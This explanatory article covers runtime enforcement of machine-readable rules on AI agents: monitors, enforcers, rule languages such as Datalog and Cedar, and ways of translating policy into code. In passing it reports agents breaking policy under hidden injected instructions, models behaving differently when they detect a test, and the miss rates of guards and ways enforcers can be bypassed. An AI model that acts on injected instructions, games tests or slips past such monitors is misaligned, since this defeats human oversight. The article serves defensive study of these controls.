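# Runtime enforcement of machine-readable fairness, privacy and safety rules in AI systems

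## What does it mean to enforce a rule while an AI system is running?

Runtime enforcement means checking a system's actions against written rules while the system runs, and intervening before a violation takes effect. Researchers apply it to AI systems that handle personal data, decide on applications, steer robots or do office work through software tools. This differs from enforcement in the ordinary legal sense, which usually means ending or punishing a violation that has already happened, as *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) points out.

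Runtime checks are one of three common ways to make an AI system meet a requirement. A developer can also train the system to meet it, or test the system before release.

Training lowers the rate of violations without bringing it to zero. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, a small language model, as an agent, meaning that it carried out tasks by calling software tools. Yu graded the agent's runs with a rule checker and trained it to prefer the runs without violations. On new tasks, in which attackers had hidden instructions in the data, the share of runs with at least one forbidden action fell from 37.2% to 10.3%. Larger models that are only given the rules in their instructions also break them. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) gave an airline's policy to two OpenAI models and found violations in 52% of GPT-4o's runs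 and 20% of GPT-5's. Both models are old by now and newer ones probably do better, but a lower rate still doesn't guarantee that any given run will follow the rules.

Training also can't prevent some violations, because the model doesn't have the information it needs to tell that an action breaks a rule. In one scenario from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026), a user tells an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, but one harmless-looking file in it is restricted to HR and management. Wu and Gong built 60 such risky cases, deliberately hiding the restrictions from the model, and each of five models broke policy in 54 to 59 of them.

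Testing before release can miss rare failures. If a system misbehaves once in 100,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of missing it, while a service with a million requests a day will produce about ten cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to extrapolate from small tests to as many as a thousand times more queries, which narrows the gap between testing and real use. Some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Model checking, a stricter form of advance checking, covers every possible run of a mathematical model of the system, but it requires an accurate model, and nobody has one for a large neural network working with live databases and customers.

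Runtime verification examines only the run that is taking place, so it works even on a system whose internals are unknown (Bollig, 2026, *Runtime Verification*). However, it covers only what the checking component can observe and only the rules that somebody has written down. It also combines well with training. When Yu kept the rule checker on after training, it intervened in 8.8% of runs, down from 39.2% before training.

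### A lender with three rules

Consider a lender whose AI assistant reads applicants' files, decides on loans, pays out money and writes to customers. The lender sets three rules:

- Consent rule: the assistant may not use an applicant's data for marketing without that applicant's consent.
- Approval-gap rule: at each review, the approval rates of two groups of applicants, A and B, may differ by at most 20 percentage points.
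- Payment rule: no payment above $10,000 goes out without human approval.

Together they form the lender's rule set. An event is one recorded action or observation, such as a data use, a loan decision, a payment request or a customer's click on "I agree". The trace is the sequence of events so far. A predicate is a true-or-false statement that a rule tests, for example "the amount exceeds $10,000" or "this applicant has consented".

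A monitor reads the trace and reports whether a rule is broken, without changing what the system does. In Bollig's account, it can give three verdicts: true, false, and not yet known. For a rule of the form "this must never happen", the monitor normally cannot return "true" while the system is still running, because the next event might break the rule. The lender's consent monitor will therefore show "not yet known" for years if the rule is not broken.

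An enforcer observes a system as a monitor does, but it can also block, change or trigger actions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes enforcement as monitoring extended by active correction. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) makes the same distinction for fairness, where a monitor estimates how fair a sequence of decisions has been, while an enforcer may overwrite decisions to keep that measure within a target range. Despite its name, the reference monitor, an older term from security engineering, is also an enforcer. *VIGIL* (2026) defines it as a trusted component that mediates every security-relevant event and cannot be bypassed.

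### One payment, step by step

Suppose the assistant has granted a loan and calls the payment tool to send $14,000 to the applicant, as payment 881. The enforcer sits between the assistant and the tool and holds the call before any money moves.

It then writes an event to the trace. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives an event five parts: an identifier, the source, the kind of event, a timestamp and the data, which in this example include the amount and the payee. FORGE, the enforcer described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), has one path that records messages, tool calls and their results, and another that holds each candidate action until there is a verdict.

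The next step is to evaluate the predicates. "The amount exceeds $10,000" is true. "A loan officer has approved payment 881" is false, because the trace contains no such approval. It would still be false if the assistant had written "approved by the loan officer" in its request, since, as Ferrando stresses, a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. The evidence has to come from a source the assistant cannot write to, such as the officer's own login, and has to name this payment, so that an approval for one customer cannot release money to another.

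Because the payment would break the rule, the enforcer can block the call, replace it with another action (which then needs its own check), or hold it and send it to a loan officer. If it blocks the call, it usually returns the reason to the agent. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the enforcer computes the state that the call would lead to and tests it. If the test fails, the enforcer discards that state and sends structured feedback so that the agent can look for another route. The lender's assistant might then request approval. Once the officer agrees, the approval enters the trace as an event, and the same payment passes on the next attempt.

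Attempted and completed actions need separate treatment in the trace. If a monitor checks the rule "the assistant never requests an unapproved payment", a single blocked request makes its verdict permanently false. An enforcer that blocked payments whenever this verdict was false would then refuse every later payment, even approved ones. Ferrando's remedy is to keep the attempt on record for auditors but have the enforcer test only whether the current request is permissible given the actions that have taken effect.

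Sending an action to a person for approval does not guarantee that the person looks at it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study Anthropic paid for, one prompt was swapped for a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a loan officer with a personal stake in the outcome may well do better. Still, the payment rule ensures only that an approval is recorded, however little thought went into it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) accordingly treats human approval as one more step in the trace, which a rule can require but which can itself go wrong.

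### What each rule has to look up

The three rules look alike on paper, but they require different records.

| Rule | What the check reads | What the enforcer stores | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The data use and the applicant's earlier choices | A dated consent history for every applicant | Block the use |
| Approval gap | The decision, the applicant's group and all decisions so far | Four running counts | Replace the decision |
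| Payment | The payment and one approval | One approval per large payment | Hold the payment for an officer |

The payment rule is the simplest. The enforcer reads the amount from the current action and looks up one fact.

The consent rule depends on history. Hublet and colleagues write a general version of it in temporal logic, a logic with operators such as "always" and "once in the past". Adapted to the lender, it becomes:

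```
ALWAYS (FORALL applicant, data.
  uses(applicant, data, "marketing")
    IMPLIES ONCE consents(applicant, "marketing"))
```

In words, whenever the system uses an applicant's data for marketing, that applicant must have consented at the same moment or earlier. The formula has a gap, because it stays satisfied even after the applicant withdraws consent. A version that respects withdrawal has to compare dates, since the order of consent and withdrawal determines whether the use is allowed. For example, a marketing email in July is a violation if the applicant consented in March and withdrew in June, but not if they withdrew in March and consented in June.

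The approval-gap rule concerns many people at once. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, compute such a gap from four counts: the applicants seen so far in each group, $n_A$ and $n_B$, and the number accepted in each, $n_{A1}$ and $n_{B1}$. The lender's rule then requires, at every review,

$$\left|\frac{n_{A1}}{n_A}-\frac{n_{B1}}{n_B}\right|\le 0.20.$$

Say the assistant has approved 30 of 50 applicants from group A and 16 of 40 from group B. The rates are 60% and 40%, so the gap is exactly at the 20-point limit. If the assistant rejects the next applicant from group B, that group's rate drops to 16 in 41, or 39.0%, and the gap grows to 21 points. If it approves the applicant, the gap shrinks to 18.5 points. Nothing in the applicant's file makes the rejection a violation. If the review falls right after this decision, the enforcer has to turn the rejection into an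 approval. Cano and colleagues' "shield" is designed to make such replacements at the lowest total cost.

The rule applies its limit at reviews because a gap in hiring rates is weak evidence of bias after only a few decisions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the example of an employer that has seen six candidates, three from each group, and has hired one from the first group and two from the second. The hiring rates already differ by 33 percentage points. If the limit applied after every decision, the enforcer would have to override the assistant constantly in the first days.

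### When a block really prevents the violation

Ferrando proves that an enforcer which allows or blocks actions prevents every violation from taking effect if four conditions hold. First, every action with an effect passes through the enforcer. Second, checks and effects happen one at a time, so that each check uses the true current state. Third, the enforcer rejects every action that would break the rule. Fourth, a rejection or a crash of the enforcer stops the action.

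Each condition can fail at the lender. If the assistant can also reach the bank through a second, unguarded connection, it can bypass the payment rule. If the enforcer lets payments through whenever it runs out of time, a slow database can let a forbidden payment through. The condition that actions be checked one at a time is easier to overlook. Suppose the lender runs two copies of the assistant, with 30 of 50 applicants approved in group A and 17 of 41 in group B. A review is due, and each copy rejects a group B applicant at the same time. Checked separately, each rejection leaves a gap of 19.5 points and passes, but the two together lower group B's approvals to 17 of 43 and widen the gap to 20.5 points, which breaks the rule.

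Sometimes interception is impossible. A lender that rents its assistant from an outside company may receive only logs of what the assistant has already done. Kaptein and colleagues point out that checks on such logs can detect and record violations but cannot prevent them, so the lender can only monitor the assistant, not enforce rules on it. Even with full control over the system, some rules are hard or impossible to enforce because of their logical form or because the enforcer cannot control the events they cover.

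### Explicit logic and learned guards

The payment check above is a few lines of ordinary code. Hong and colleagues call such checks symbolic guardrails and contrast them with guards that are learned models, typically a second language model that classifies the proposed action as acceptable or unacceptable.

A symbolic guardrail can guarantee that an action that fails its test is blocked, however the agent came to propose it. Hong and colleagues tested this on three sets of tasks, for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. Without the guardrails, 20% to 78% of runs broke at least one rule that explicit logic could have enforced. With them, none did. That result is partly true by definition, because the checks that blocked the calls also defined the violations. The effect on usefulness is more informative. The in-car assistant's success rate rose from 59% to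 72% despite the blocked actions, and none of the other agents' rates fell. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error message shows the agent what to correct.

A learned guard can handle requirements that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as "do nothing the user would object to", but it enforces them only with some rate of error. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for such a guard on Anthropic's coding agent. The guard's fast first stage let through 6.6% of a set of real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, and it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The set of unwanted actions held only 52 examples, so the two-stage guard's true miss rate could plausibly be between about a tenth and nearly a third. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined,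 the guard correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

A learned guard can still be useful despite these weaknesses. In the study with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's guard blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people mostly approved. But that rate was measured on the test set, and an attacker will search for actions the guard misses.

Many real rules mix the two kinds of guard. The lender's payment rule compares a number with a limit and looks up an approval, so it needs no learned component. The consent rule contains the word "marketing". If the assistant writes an email about a customer's existing loan and mentions a new credit card at the end, some component has to decide whether that is marketing. A classifier is the obvious choice. If it recognises 95% of marketing emails and the assistant tries to send 10,000 of them to people who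 never consented, about 500 will go out, even though the enforcer applies the formula correctly every time.

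## How does a written norm become an executable rule?

An enforcer needs rules with exact syntax and a fixed meaning, but companies and legislators write prose. Someone has to choose a rule language, decide which recorded events correspond to the norm's terms, and write a rule that allows and forbids the same things as the original. Four kinds of rule language are common, and they differ in how much of the lender's consent and payment rules they can express.

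### If-then-unless rules

SLEEC rules (the letters stand for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) read almost like English. Researchers use them mainly for robots. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) gives their basic form as "when trigger then response". The word "within" adds a deadline, "unless" adds an exception, and "otherwise" adds a fallback. A care robot in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), for example, has to inform its user within 10 minutes at mealtimes, unless the user is occupied, in which case it reminds them later. The lender could write:

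```
when PaymentRequested then ReleasePayment
  unless (amount > 10000 and not officerApproved) then HoldPayment

when MarketingUseRequested then AllowUse
  unless (not consentCurrent) then RefuseUse

when ConsentWithdrawn then StopMarketing within 2 days
  otherwise NotifyManager
```

The lender's original rules had no deadline, so the third rule is an addition to show one.

Lawyers, ethicists and regulators can work with this notation, according to *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025). The notation separates events, which happen at an instant, from measures, which are values the system can look up at any time. In the lender's second rule, `consentCurrent` is a measure that another program has to work out from the history of consents and withdrawals. A mistake in that program would not be visible in the rule.

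Exceptions are the main strength of this form, but "unless" is ambiguous once a rule has two of them. Suppose the lender releases payments unless the amount is over the limit, unless the payee's bank is closed. Logicians often read "p unless q" as "p or q". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that a chain of exceptions can then become either of two formulas, which are not equivalent:

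$$p\lor q\lor r \qquad\text{or}\qquad (p\lor q)\land(p\lor r).$$

Let $p$ mean that the payment goes out, $q$ that it is over the limit, and $r$ that the bank is closed. At noon the lender holds a $14,000 payment, so $p$ is false, $q$ is true and $r$ is false. The first formula is true. The second is false, because neither $p$ nor $r$ holds, so under that reading the lender has broken its own rule by holding the payment. The remedy in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* is to replace "unless" with explicit branches:

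```
IF bankClosed THEN PostponePayment
ELSE IF amount > 10000 AND NOT officerApproved THEN HoldPayment
ELSE ReleasePayment
```

The order of the branches now also determines what happens to an unapproved $14,000 payment at night. De Sanctis and colleagues also put their exceptions in a fixed order, and they let each rule have a scope, such as "hospital" or "night-time", outside which it does not apply. Once the meaning of "unless" is fixed, software can translate the rules into classical logic and work out which obligations follow from a set of observations, as *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) demonstrates.

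### Temporal logic

Temporal logic can express the history that a SLEEC rule leaves to a measure. The simple consent formula with ONCE had a gap, since it stayed satisfied after an applicant withdrew consent. The operator SINCE closes it:

```
ALWAYS (FORALL applicant, data.
  uses(applicant, data, "marketing") IMPLIES
    ((NOT withdraws(applicant, "marketing"))
       SINCE consents(applicant, "marketing")))
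```

"A SINCE B" holds if B happened at some point up to now and A has held at every point after it. After a withdrawal, any marketing use therefore breaks the rule until the applicant consents again.

The payment rule becomes:

```
ALWAYS (FORALL payment, amount.
  (pays(payment, amount) AND amount > 10000) IMPLIES
    (EXISTS officer. ONCE[0, 7 days] approves(officer, payment)))
```

The optional bracket after ONCE requires the approval to be at most a week old. The variable `payment` appears on both sides and ties each approval to its own payment. Hublet and colleagues use this kind of logic, called metric first-order temporal logic. "Metric" refers to the time limits and "first-order" to the variables.

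The same brackets can state a future deadline, such as "erase the data within 30 days". Exceptions must be added as extra conditions, which makes long formulas hard to read. Chains of influence are even harder to express. A formula can describe information moving from a file to a summary and then to an email if it names both steps, but a chain of unknown length needs recursion, which the standard form of this logic lacks.

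### Datalog

Datalog began as a database query language and does have recursion. A Datalog rule has a conclusion on the left, which holds whenever all the conditions on the right hold. FORGE, the enforcer from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, takes its rules in this form. For the lender they might be:

```
Deny(a) :- Payment(a, amount), amount > 10000, not Approved(a).

WithdrawnSince(p, t) :- Consented(p, t), Withdrew(p, t2), t2 > t.
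ActiveConsent(p)     :- Consented(p, t), not WithdrawnSince(p, t).

UsesDataOf(e, p) :- ReadsFile(e, p).
UsesDataOf(e, p) :- DependsOn(e, e2), UsesDataOf(e2, p).
Deny(a) :- MarketingEmail(a), UsesDataOf(a, p), not ActiveConsent(p).
```

Suppose the assistant reads an applicant's tax file, summarizes it, and a week later uses the summary to draft an email with a credit-card offer. The email never mentions the file. The first `UsesDataOf` rule marks the reading of the file, and the second passes the mark to the summary and then to the email. The last rule blocks the email unless the applicant's consent is still active. The temporal formula above would catch this case only if the system itself reported the email as a use of the applicant's data.

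Datalog treats anything it cannot derive as false, so missing records have different effects in different rules. If the lender's database loses an approval, the enforcer holds a payment that it should have released, which is a minor problem, but a lost withdrawal of consent causes it to allow a forbidden email. Rule writers should check what happens when the records behind each predicate are missing.

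FORGE evaluates its rules only when an agent is about to act. It can therefore block an action that comes too late, but it cannot detect a missed deadline if the agent never acts.

### Cedar, an authorization language

Authorization languages answer a narrower question, namely whether a given user or program may perform a given action on a given resource. Cedar, from Amazon Web Services, is one of them. Cedar refuses a request unless at least one "permit" rule authorizes it, as *RAISE* (2026) explains, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides any permit. The lender's rules could read:

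```
permit (principal, action == Action::"SendPayment", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"SendPayment", resource)
when   { context.amount > 10000 }
unless { context.officerApproved };

permit (principal, action == Action::"UseForMarketing", resource)
when   { resource.applicant.marketingConsent };
```

The payment rules contain a trap. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a rule that raises an error while it decides a request. If a $14,000 payment arrives without the field `officerApproved`, the "forbid" rule raises an error and drops out, the "permit" rule remains, and the money goes out. A single rule that states the conditions for permission is safer:

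```
permit (principal, action == Action::"SendPayment", resource)
when   { context.amount <= 10000 || context.officerApproved };
```

If the same field is missing, Cedar skips this rule too, but it then denies the payment because no remaining rule permits it. Cedar's validator can catch the original mistake before deployment if the schema, which lists the fields that rules may use, correctly marks the field as optional.

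Cedar keeps no history, so it needs a ready-made value for whether an applicant's consent is current, as SLEEC does. It also cannot start an action when a deadline arrives. In exchange, its rules are easy to analyse, because Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (*Cedar*, 2024) designed the language so that software can translate its rules completely into logic. The lender can then check whether a rewritten rule set permits exactly the same requests as the old one. If it doesn't, the software returns a request that one set permits and the other doesn't.

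| Language | History | Deadlines | Exceptions | Chains of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLEEC rules | Only as a stored value | Built in | Built in, but the order must be explicit | Only as a stored value |
| Temporal logic | Built in | Built in | As extra conditions | A fixed number of steps |
| Datalog | As dated facts | Can refuse a late action | As negated conditions | Built in |
| Cedar | Only as a supplied value | Can refuse a late action | Built in | Only as a supplied value |

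An entry such as "only as a stored value" means that the requirement can still be implemented, but part of it is written in ordinary code, which none of the language's checks cover.

### Article 7(1) of the GDPR

A rule can be valid in its language and still differ from the norm it came from. There is a well-documented case in DAPRECO, a set of 966 formulas that covers most of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Legal experts helped validate a small part of DAPRECO, including the formula for Article 7(1). That article requires anyone who processes personal data on the basis of consent to be able to demonstrate that the person consented.

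Hublet and colleagues converted DAPRECO into temporal logic and examined this formula. Without the details, it reads:

```
ALWAYS (
  (processes(data) AND givesConsent(person))
    IMPLIES ableToDemonstrate(consent))
```

The formula doesn't refer to the past, so its condition is true only if the processing and the act of consent happen at the same moment. Suppose an applicant clicks "I agree" on 3 March and the lender uses the data on 10 July. The condition is never true because the two events happen on different days, so the lender satisfies the formula even if it has lost every record of the click.

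The repair takes one word:

```
ALWAYS (
  (processes(data) AND ONCE givesConsent(person))
    IMPLIES ableToDemonstrate(consent))
```

On 10 July the condition is now true, so the lender has to be able to show the consent from March. If it can't, an enforcer blocks the use of the data. Hublet and colleagues used their tool WhyEnf to confirm that an enforcer can guarantee compliance with the repaired rule, provided the system asks for permission before it processes anything.

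Even the repaired formula does not forbid processing without consent. If the applicant never consented, the condition is false again and the formula has no effect. A separate rule has to cover that case, as the lender's consent rule does.

The legal experts had reviewed the formulas for accuracy, completeness, correctness, consistency and conciseness, but they missed the error. Hublet and colleagues see two likely reasons. First, nobody had documented what the predicates meant, so the reviewers could not compare them with the law. One predicate tied the processing to a purpose, although the article refers to consent, and the consent predicate did not record to whom the person had given consent. Second, the original logic represented time in such a complicated way that even its expert users made mistakes with it.

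The diagnosis also has weaknesses. Part of the original notation had no formal meaning, so Hublet and colleagues had to reconstruct one from descriptions in earlier papers. Their case study didn't involve lawyers either. But the error is simple enough that a lawyer could probably have found it by working through two dated events, as above, without reading any logic.

Hublet and colleagues set four requirements for a legal rule that an enforcer is to apply:

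- It must be enforceable. Some enforcer must be able to keep the rule satisfied at all times, using only the events it can block or trigger.
- It must be instrumentable. The real system must report the events that the rule mentions and obey the enforcer's commands. The lender's payment rule fails here if the bank reports payments only after they have gone out.
- It must be faithful. The rule must capture an acceptable interpretation of the law, and the definition of each predicate must be precise enough for programmers to record the right events.
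- It must be understandable to both technical and legal experts after moderate training.

Software can check only the first requirement. For the others, Hublet and colleagues propose that a lawyer and a technical expert work together, agreeing on the predicates before they write the formula.

### Translation by language models

Carefully translating written norms into executable rules is slow, and since 2025 several groups have used language models for it. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) puts the human effort at five to eight minutes per rule. Its pipeline, Policy→Tests, turns each passage into a record with separate fields for the people it binds, the requirement, the conditions and the exceptions. It processed four long policy documents for about $20.

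Datla and colleagues compared these records with ones written by human annotators. Of the passages in which the humans found a rule, the pipeline produced at least one rule, right or wrong, for 55% in the EU AI Act and 76% in HIPAA, the US health-privacy rule. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between the content of its fields and the human version was only 0.24 to 0.30. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini, a small and by now old model, covered 94% of the passages but reached a similarity of just 0.39. Finding the passages that contain rules thus seems much easier than getting the rules right. Datla and colleagues list recurrent errors, including dropped qualifiers and problems with nested exceptions, unclear time conditions and references to other clauses. Only 58.8% of the 427 extracted rules had an objective test for compliance.

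In a small trial, Datla and colleagues turned three HIPAA rules into checks on an assistant's answers. Violations fell from 34% to 5% on 60 prompts, most of them written to provoke a violation. However, they had chosen rules that could be tested by checking the answer, so the trial provides little evidence about the other rules.

Low similarity scores may also exaggerate the problem, because two people can write the same rule in different words. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) used their system to translate 714 sentences about access rights into rules. The result exactly matched the annotator's version for 44.5% of the sentences, but the researchers judged that 95.7% of the rules had the same meaning as their source sentences. They made these judgments with help from a language model and without knowing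 which system had produced each rule.

At that level of accuracy, the practical problem is finding the few wrong rules among the many right ones. A compiler doesn't help much. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, translated 389 statements into Rego, another authorization language, and 371 of them (95.3%) compiled. They then generated tests for each compiled rule. 82.2% of the rules passed the tests with requests they should allow, and 98.9% passed the tests with requests they should refuse. The second figure is weaker evidence that the rules are correct, because the generated code refuses by default, so a rule that refuses everything would also pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most failures on requests that should be allowed to badly generated tests.

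The pipeline also derives each rule and its tests from the same extract, which records who may do what under which condition. If the model overlooks the words "with a manager's approval" during extraction, the rule permits the action without that approval and no test checks for it. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy recognise the risk and plan to generate the tests independently.

Checks on the form of a rule set also miss errors of meaning. *Text2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system, stored the translated rules as a graph of users, resources and permissions and ran five tests on it, including one for access that the graph both allows and denies. The tests caught 99.7% of 918 planted structural faults. But they caught only 11 of 120 planted errors (9.2%) in which a rule named a broader resource than the original sentence did, such as a patient's whole record instead of just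 the patient's identifier. A graph with such an error can still be well formed, so the tests may find nothing wrong. The 9.2% applies only to this kind of error, which is dangerous because it gives people more access than anyone decided to give them.

The newer system, from November, adds a check on meaning. It translates each rule back into an English sentence and asks a language model whether the source sentence states that rule. This back-translation caught 109 of the same 120 planted errors and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the correct permissions. The system's real output had errors in 31 sentences. The full check sent 75 sentences to a human reviewer, including 26 of those 31. In three of the five it missed, the rule had lost a condition.

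Conditions can also disappear after a correct translation. Habib and colleagues loaded their rules into the Policy Machine, the reference software for this type of access control, which cannot check conditions. A permission such as "students may register until registration closes" then applies at all times. As a result, 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) gave too much access. They recommend leaving conditional permissions out of the Policy Machine, which then refuses them, and having the application check the conditions.

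### Fixing the meaning before writing the rule

Checking a rule against the sentence it came from works only if the sentence has one meaning. Suppose the lender's handbook adds that branch managers may also approve payments over $10,000. A manager's approval might be enough on its own, or the lender might want it in addition to the loan officer's. No logical check can show which reading the lender intended.

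*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a reviewer settle such questions first. A language model splits the requirements into small conditions, and the reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves or rejects each one. Ordinary software uses the approved conditions to calculate which requests the final rule set must allow and which it must refuse. A model then writes the Cedar rules, and a checker compares them with this fixed target. If they differ, the model receives an example of a request that the rules handle incorrectly and tries again.

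AutoCedar's rules were equivalent to a separately written reference version in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the rules directly. The difference was larger on requests from three real requirements documents, where AutoCedar also had to choose the vocabulary. It could express 270 of the 316 requests and decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided 109 correctly.

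The review still has to catch errors in the vocabulary, because the later checks don't test for them. If the schema records only that someone has the role "loan officer", a rule can't require an officer from the applicant's own branch. The checker would confirm that the finished rules match the target, even though officers from any branch could approve the payment. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), which translates access rules into Rego, also identifies interpreting the text as the main difficulty, ahead of writing the code.

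Some words cannot get a fixed logical definition in advance. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) handles them by splitting each rule into a formula and a set of yes-or-no questions. One of its rules concerns non-disclosure agreements that cover spoken information. A language model checks whether the contract covers spoken disclosures, requires written confirmation, and sets a deadline of at most ten days for that confirmation. A logic program then combines the answers to determine whether the contract complies.

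In a test of 95 company guidelines on five contracts, PolicyGuard was right in 93.4% of the decisions, but a program that always answered "compliant" would have been right in 86.5%. A more informative measure is the F1 score for non-compliant cases, which combines the share of flagged cases that were true violations with the share of violations found. PolicyGuard scored 73.7 out of 100, while the best of four ways of asking the same model directly scored 42.9. PolicyGuard reviews contracts and does not stop actions, but the lender could still split its consent rule in the same way and use a model only to interpret the word "marketing". An auditor could then see which answer caused a wrong decision.

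### A medical policy, translated and replayed

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, applied machine translation of written rules into code to an AI agent. They used MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in which an agent reads and updates medical records, and an 88-rule policy for it. Hong and colleagues had prepared the policy and programmed 23 of its rules by hand.

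Mondl and colleagues use a generator-critic loop. The generator, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, receives the policy, the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and a Cedar schema, and writes a set of Cedar rules. The first critic, which is ordinary software, checks the syntax and the schema, looks for rules that have no effect or contradict each other, and returns any errors to the generator for up to three more attempts. The second critic, a smaller language model, checks whether the rules match the meaning of the policy. The loop ends when the rules pass both critics' checks. To make the comparison with the hand-written rules fair, Mondl and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy further restrictions into Cedar from the code behind the tools.

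Several of the rules depend on the conversation so far, which Cedar does not store. A separate program reads the conversation and passes Cedar facts such as "the user has confirmed this entry". To decide whether a doctor has confirmed the allergy check, the program searches the doctor's messages for words such as "reviewed", "verified" or "none". The two critics' approval of the Cedar rules is not evidence that this program works well.

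Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs of the agent through the rules and counted the runs in which Cedar would have blocked something. These included nearly every run that tried to write to a medical record.

| Recorded runs | Runs with a write | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, plain web requests | 89 | 89 (100%) |
| Ordinary tasks, structured tools | 84 | 79 (94.0%) |
| Ordinary tasks, structured tools and the 23 hand-written rules | 86 | 85 (98.8%) |
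| Tasks designed to provoke violations, all three set-ups | 99 | 99 (100%) |

They interpret the high rates as coverage, meaning that the translated rules enforce more of the policy than the 23 hand-written ones do. The list of which rules fired gives this some support. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, allow a write only if the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed the entry. The policy requires that exchange before every write, so a run without it violates the policy even if the medical content is correct.

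A single rule that forbids all writes would have scored 100% in every row, so the block rate can't distinguish a good translation from a blanket ban. It also provides almost no evidence about the other rules. Mondl and colleagues do not report how many runs the other rules would have blocked on their own.

At least one pair of rules is clearly too strict. The first follows the policy and forbids an urgent priority on a medical order unless the user asked for urgency. The second, copied from the tools' program code, forbids every priority except "stat", the medical term for "immediately". Together they block any order with a stated priority unless the user asked for urgency, so a doctor can't place an order marked "routine". The second rule fired 280 times. A search for contradictions would miss this problem, because an order without a stated priority satisfies both rules.

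The replay also can't show how much work the rules would prevent in practice, because a recorded agent can't react to a refusal. A live agent can restate the patient's identity, ask the doctor to confirm and try again. Mondl and colleagues did not measure whether the agent could still complete its tasks, although they warn that developers switch off protections that interfere too often. Separating coverage from over-blocking would require running the agent live with a user who can answer it, and testing each rule with one write that complies and one that doesn't. Hong and colleagues ran a live test in which the guardrails did not lower the agent's success rate, but it covered only the 23 hand-written rules.

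## Which rules can a monitor enforce at all?

Some rules are impossible to enforce even when they are translated perfectly into logic. Most of the theory on this problem comes from computer security, where researchers often call an enforcer a "monitor" even if it can stop or change a program.

The theory sets two requirements for an enforcer. It is sound if everything it lets through complies with the rule. It is transparent if it intervenes only when the rule would otherwise be broken, so that a compliant trace passes unchanged. Let $P$ be the set of traces that a rule allows, and let $E(\sigma)$ be the trace that results when the enforcer processes the trace $\sigma$. Then:

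$$\text{sound: } E(\sigma)\in P \text{ for every } \sigma \qquad\qquad \text{transparent: } \sigma\in P \Rightarrow E(\sigma)=\sigma$$

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. An enforcer that blocks every action of the lender's assistant never lets a forbidden payment through, but the lender can't do any business through the assistant.

### Enforcers that can only halt the system

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied the simplest kind of enforcer, which observes each step of a program and terminates the program if the next step would break the rule. One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The enforcer only has to remember whether the program has read a file yet. Suppose the program attempts these steps:

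```
Send, FileRead, Compute, Send
```

The enforcer allows the first `Send`. After `FileRead`, it checks for another `Send` and halts the program just before the second one. It doesn't need to predict what the program would do next, because no later step could undo the violation.

Such a rule is a safety property. If a trace violates it, some finite beginning of the trace already does, and so does every continuation of that beginning:

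$$\sigma\notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists \text{ finite prefix } \sigma' \text{ of } \sigma \text{ such that } \forall \tau \text{ extending } \sigma':\ \tau\notin P$$

Schneider showed that halting enforcers can enforce only safety properties. To see why, take a rule that a later event can still satisfy, such as "a receipt follows every payment". The assistant attempts its first step:

```
pay(881)
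```

If the enforcer allows the payment and the assistant then stops working, the trace contains a payment without a receipt, so the enforcer is not sound. If the enforcer halts the assistant before the payment, it also prevents the compliant trace `pay(881), receipt(881)`, so it is not transparent. It has to decide before it can know whether a receipt will follow. *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity* (2026) uses the same dilemma to separate rules software can check afterwards from rules it can enforce as events happen.

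Halting a program too early never violates a safety property, and several halting enforcers can run side by side and together enforce all their rules. Combining enforcers this way is no longer guaranteed to work once they can trigger actions, because one rule may require an action that another forbids.

### Liveness and deadlines

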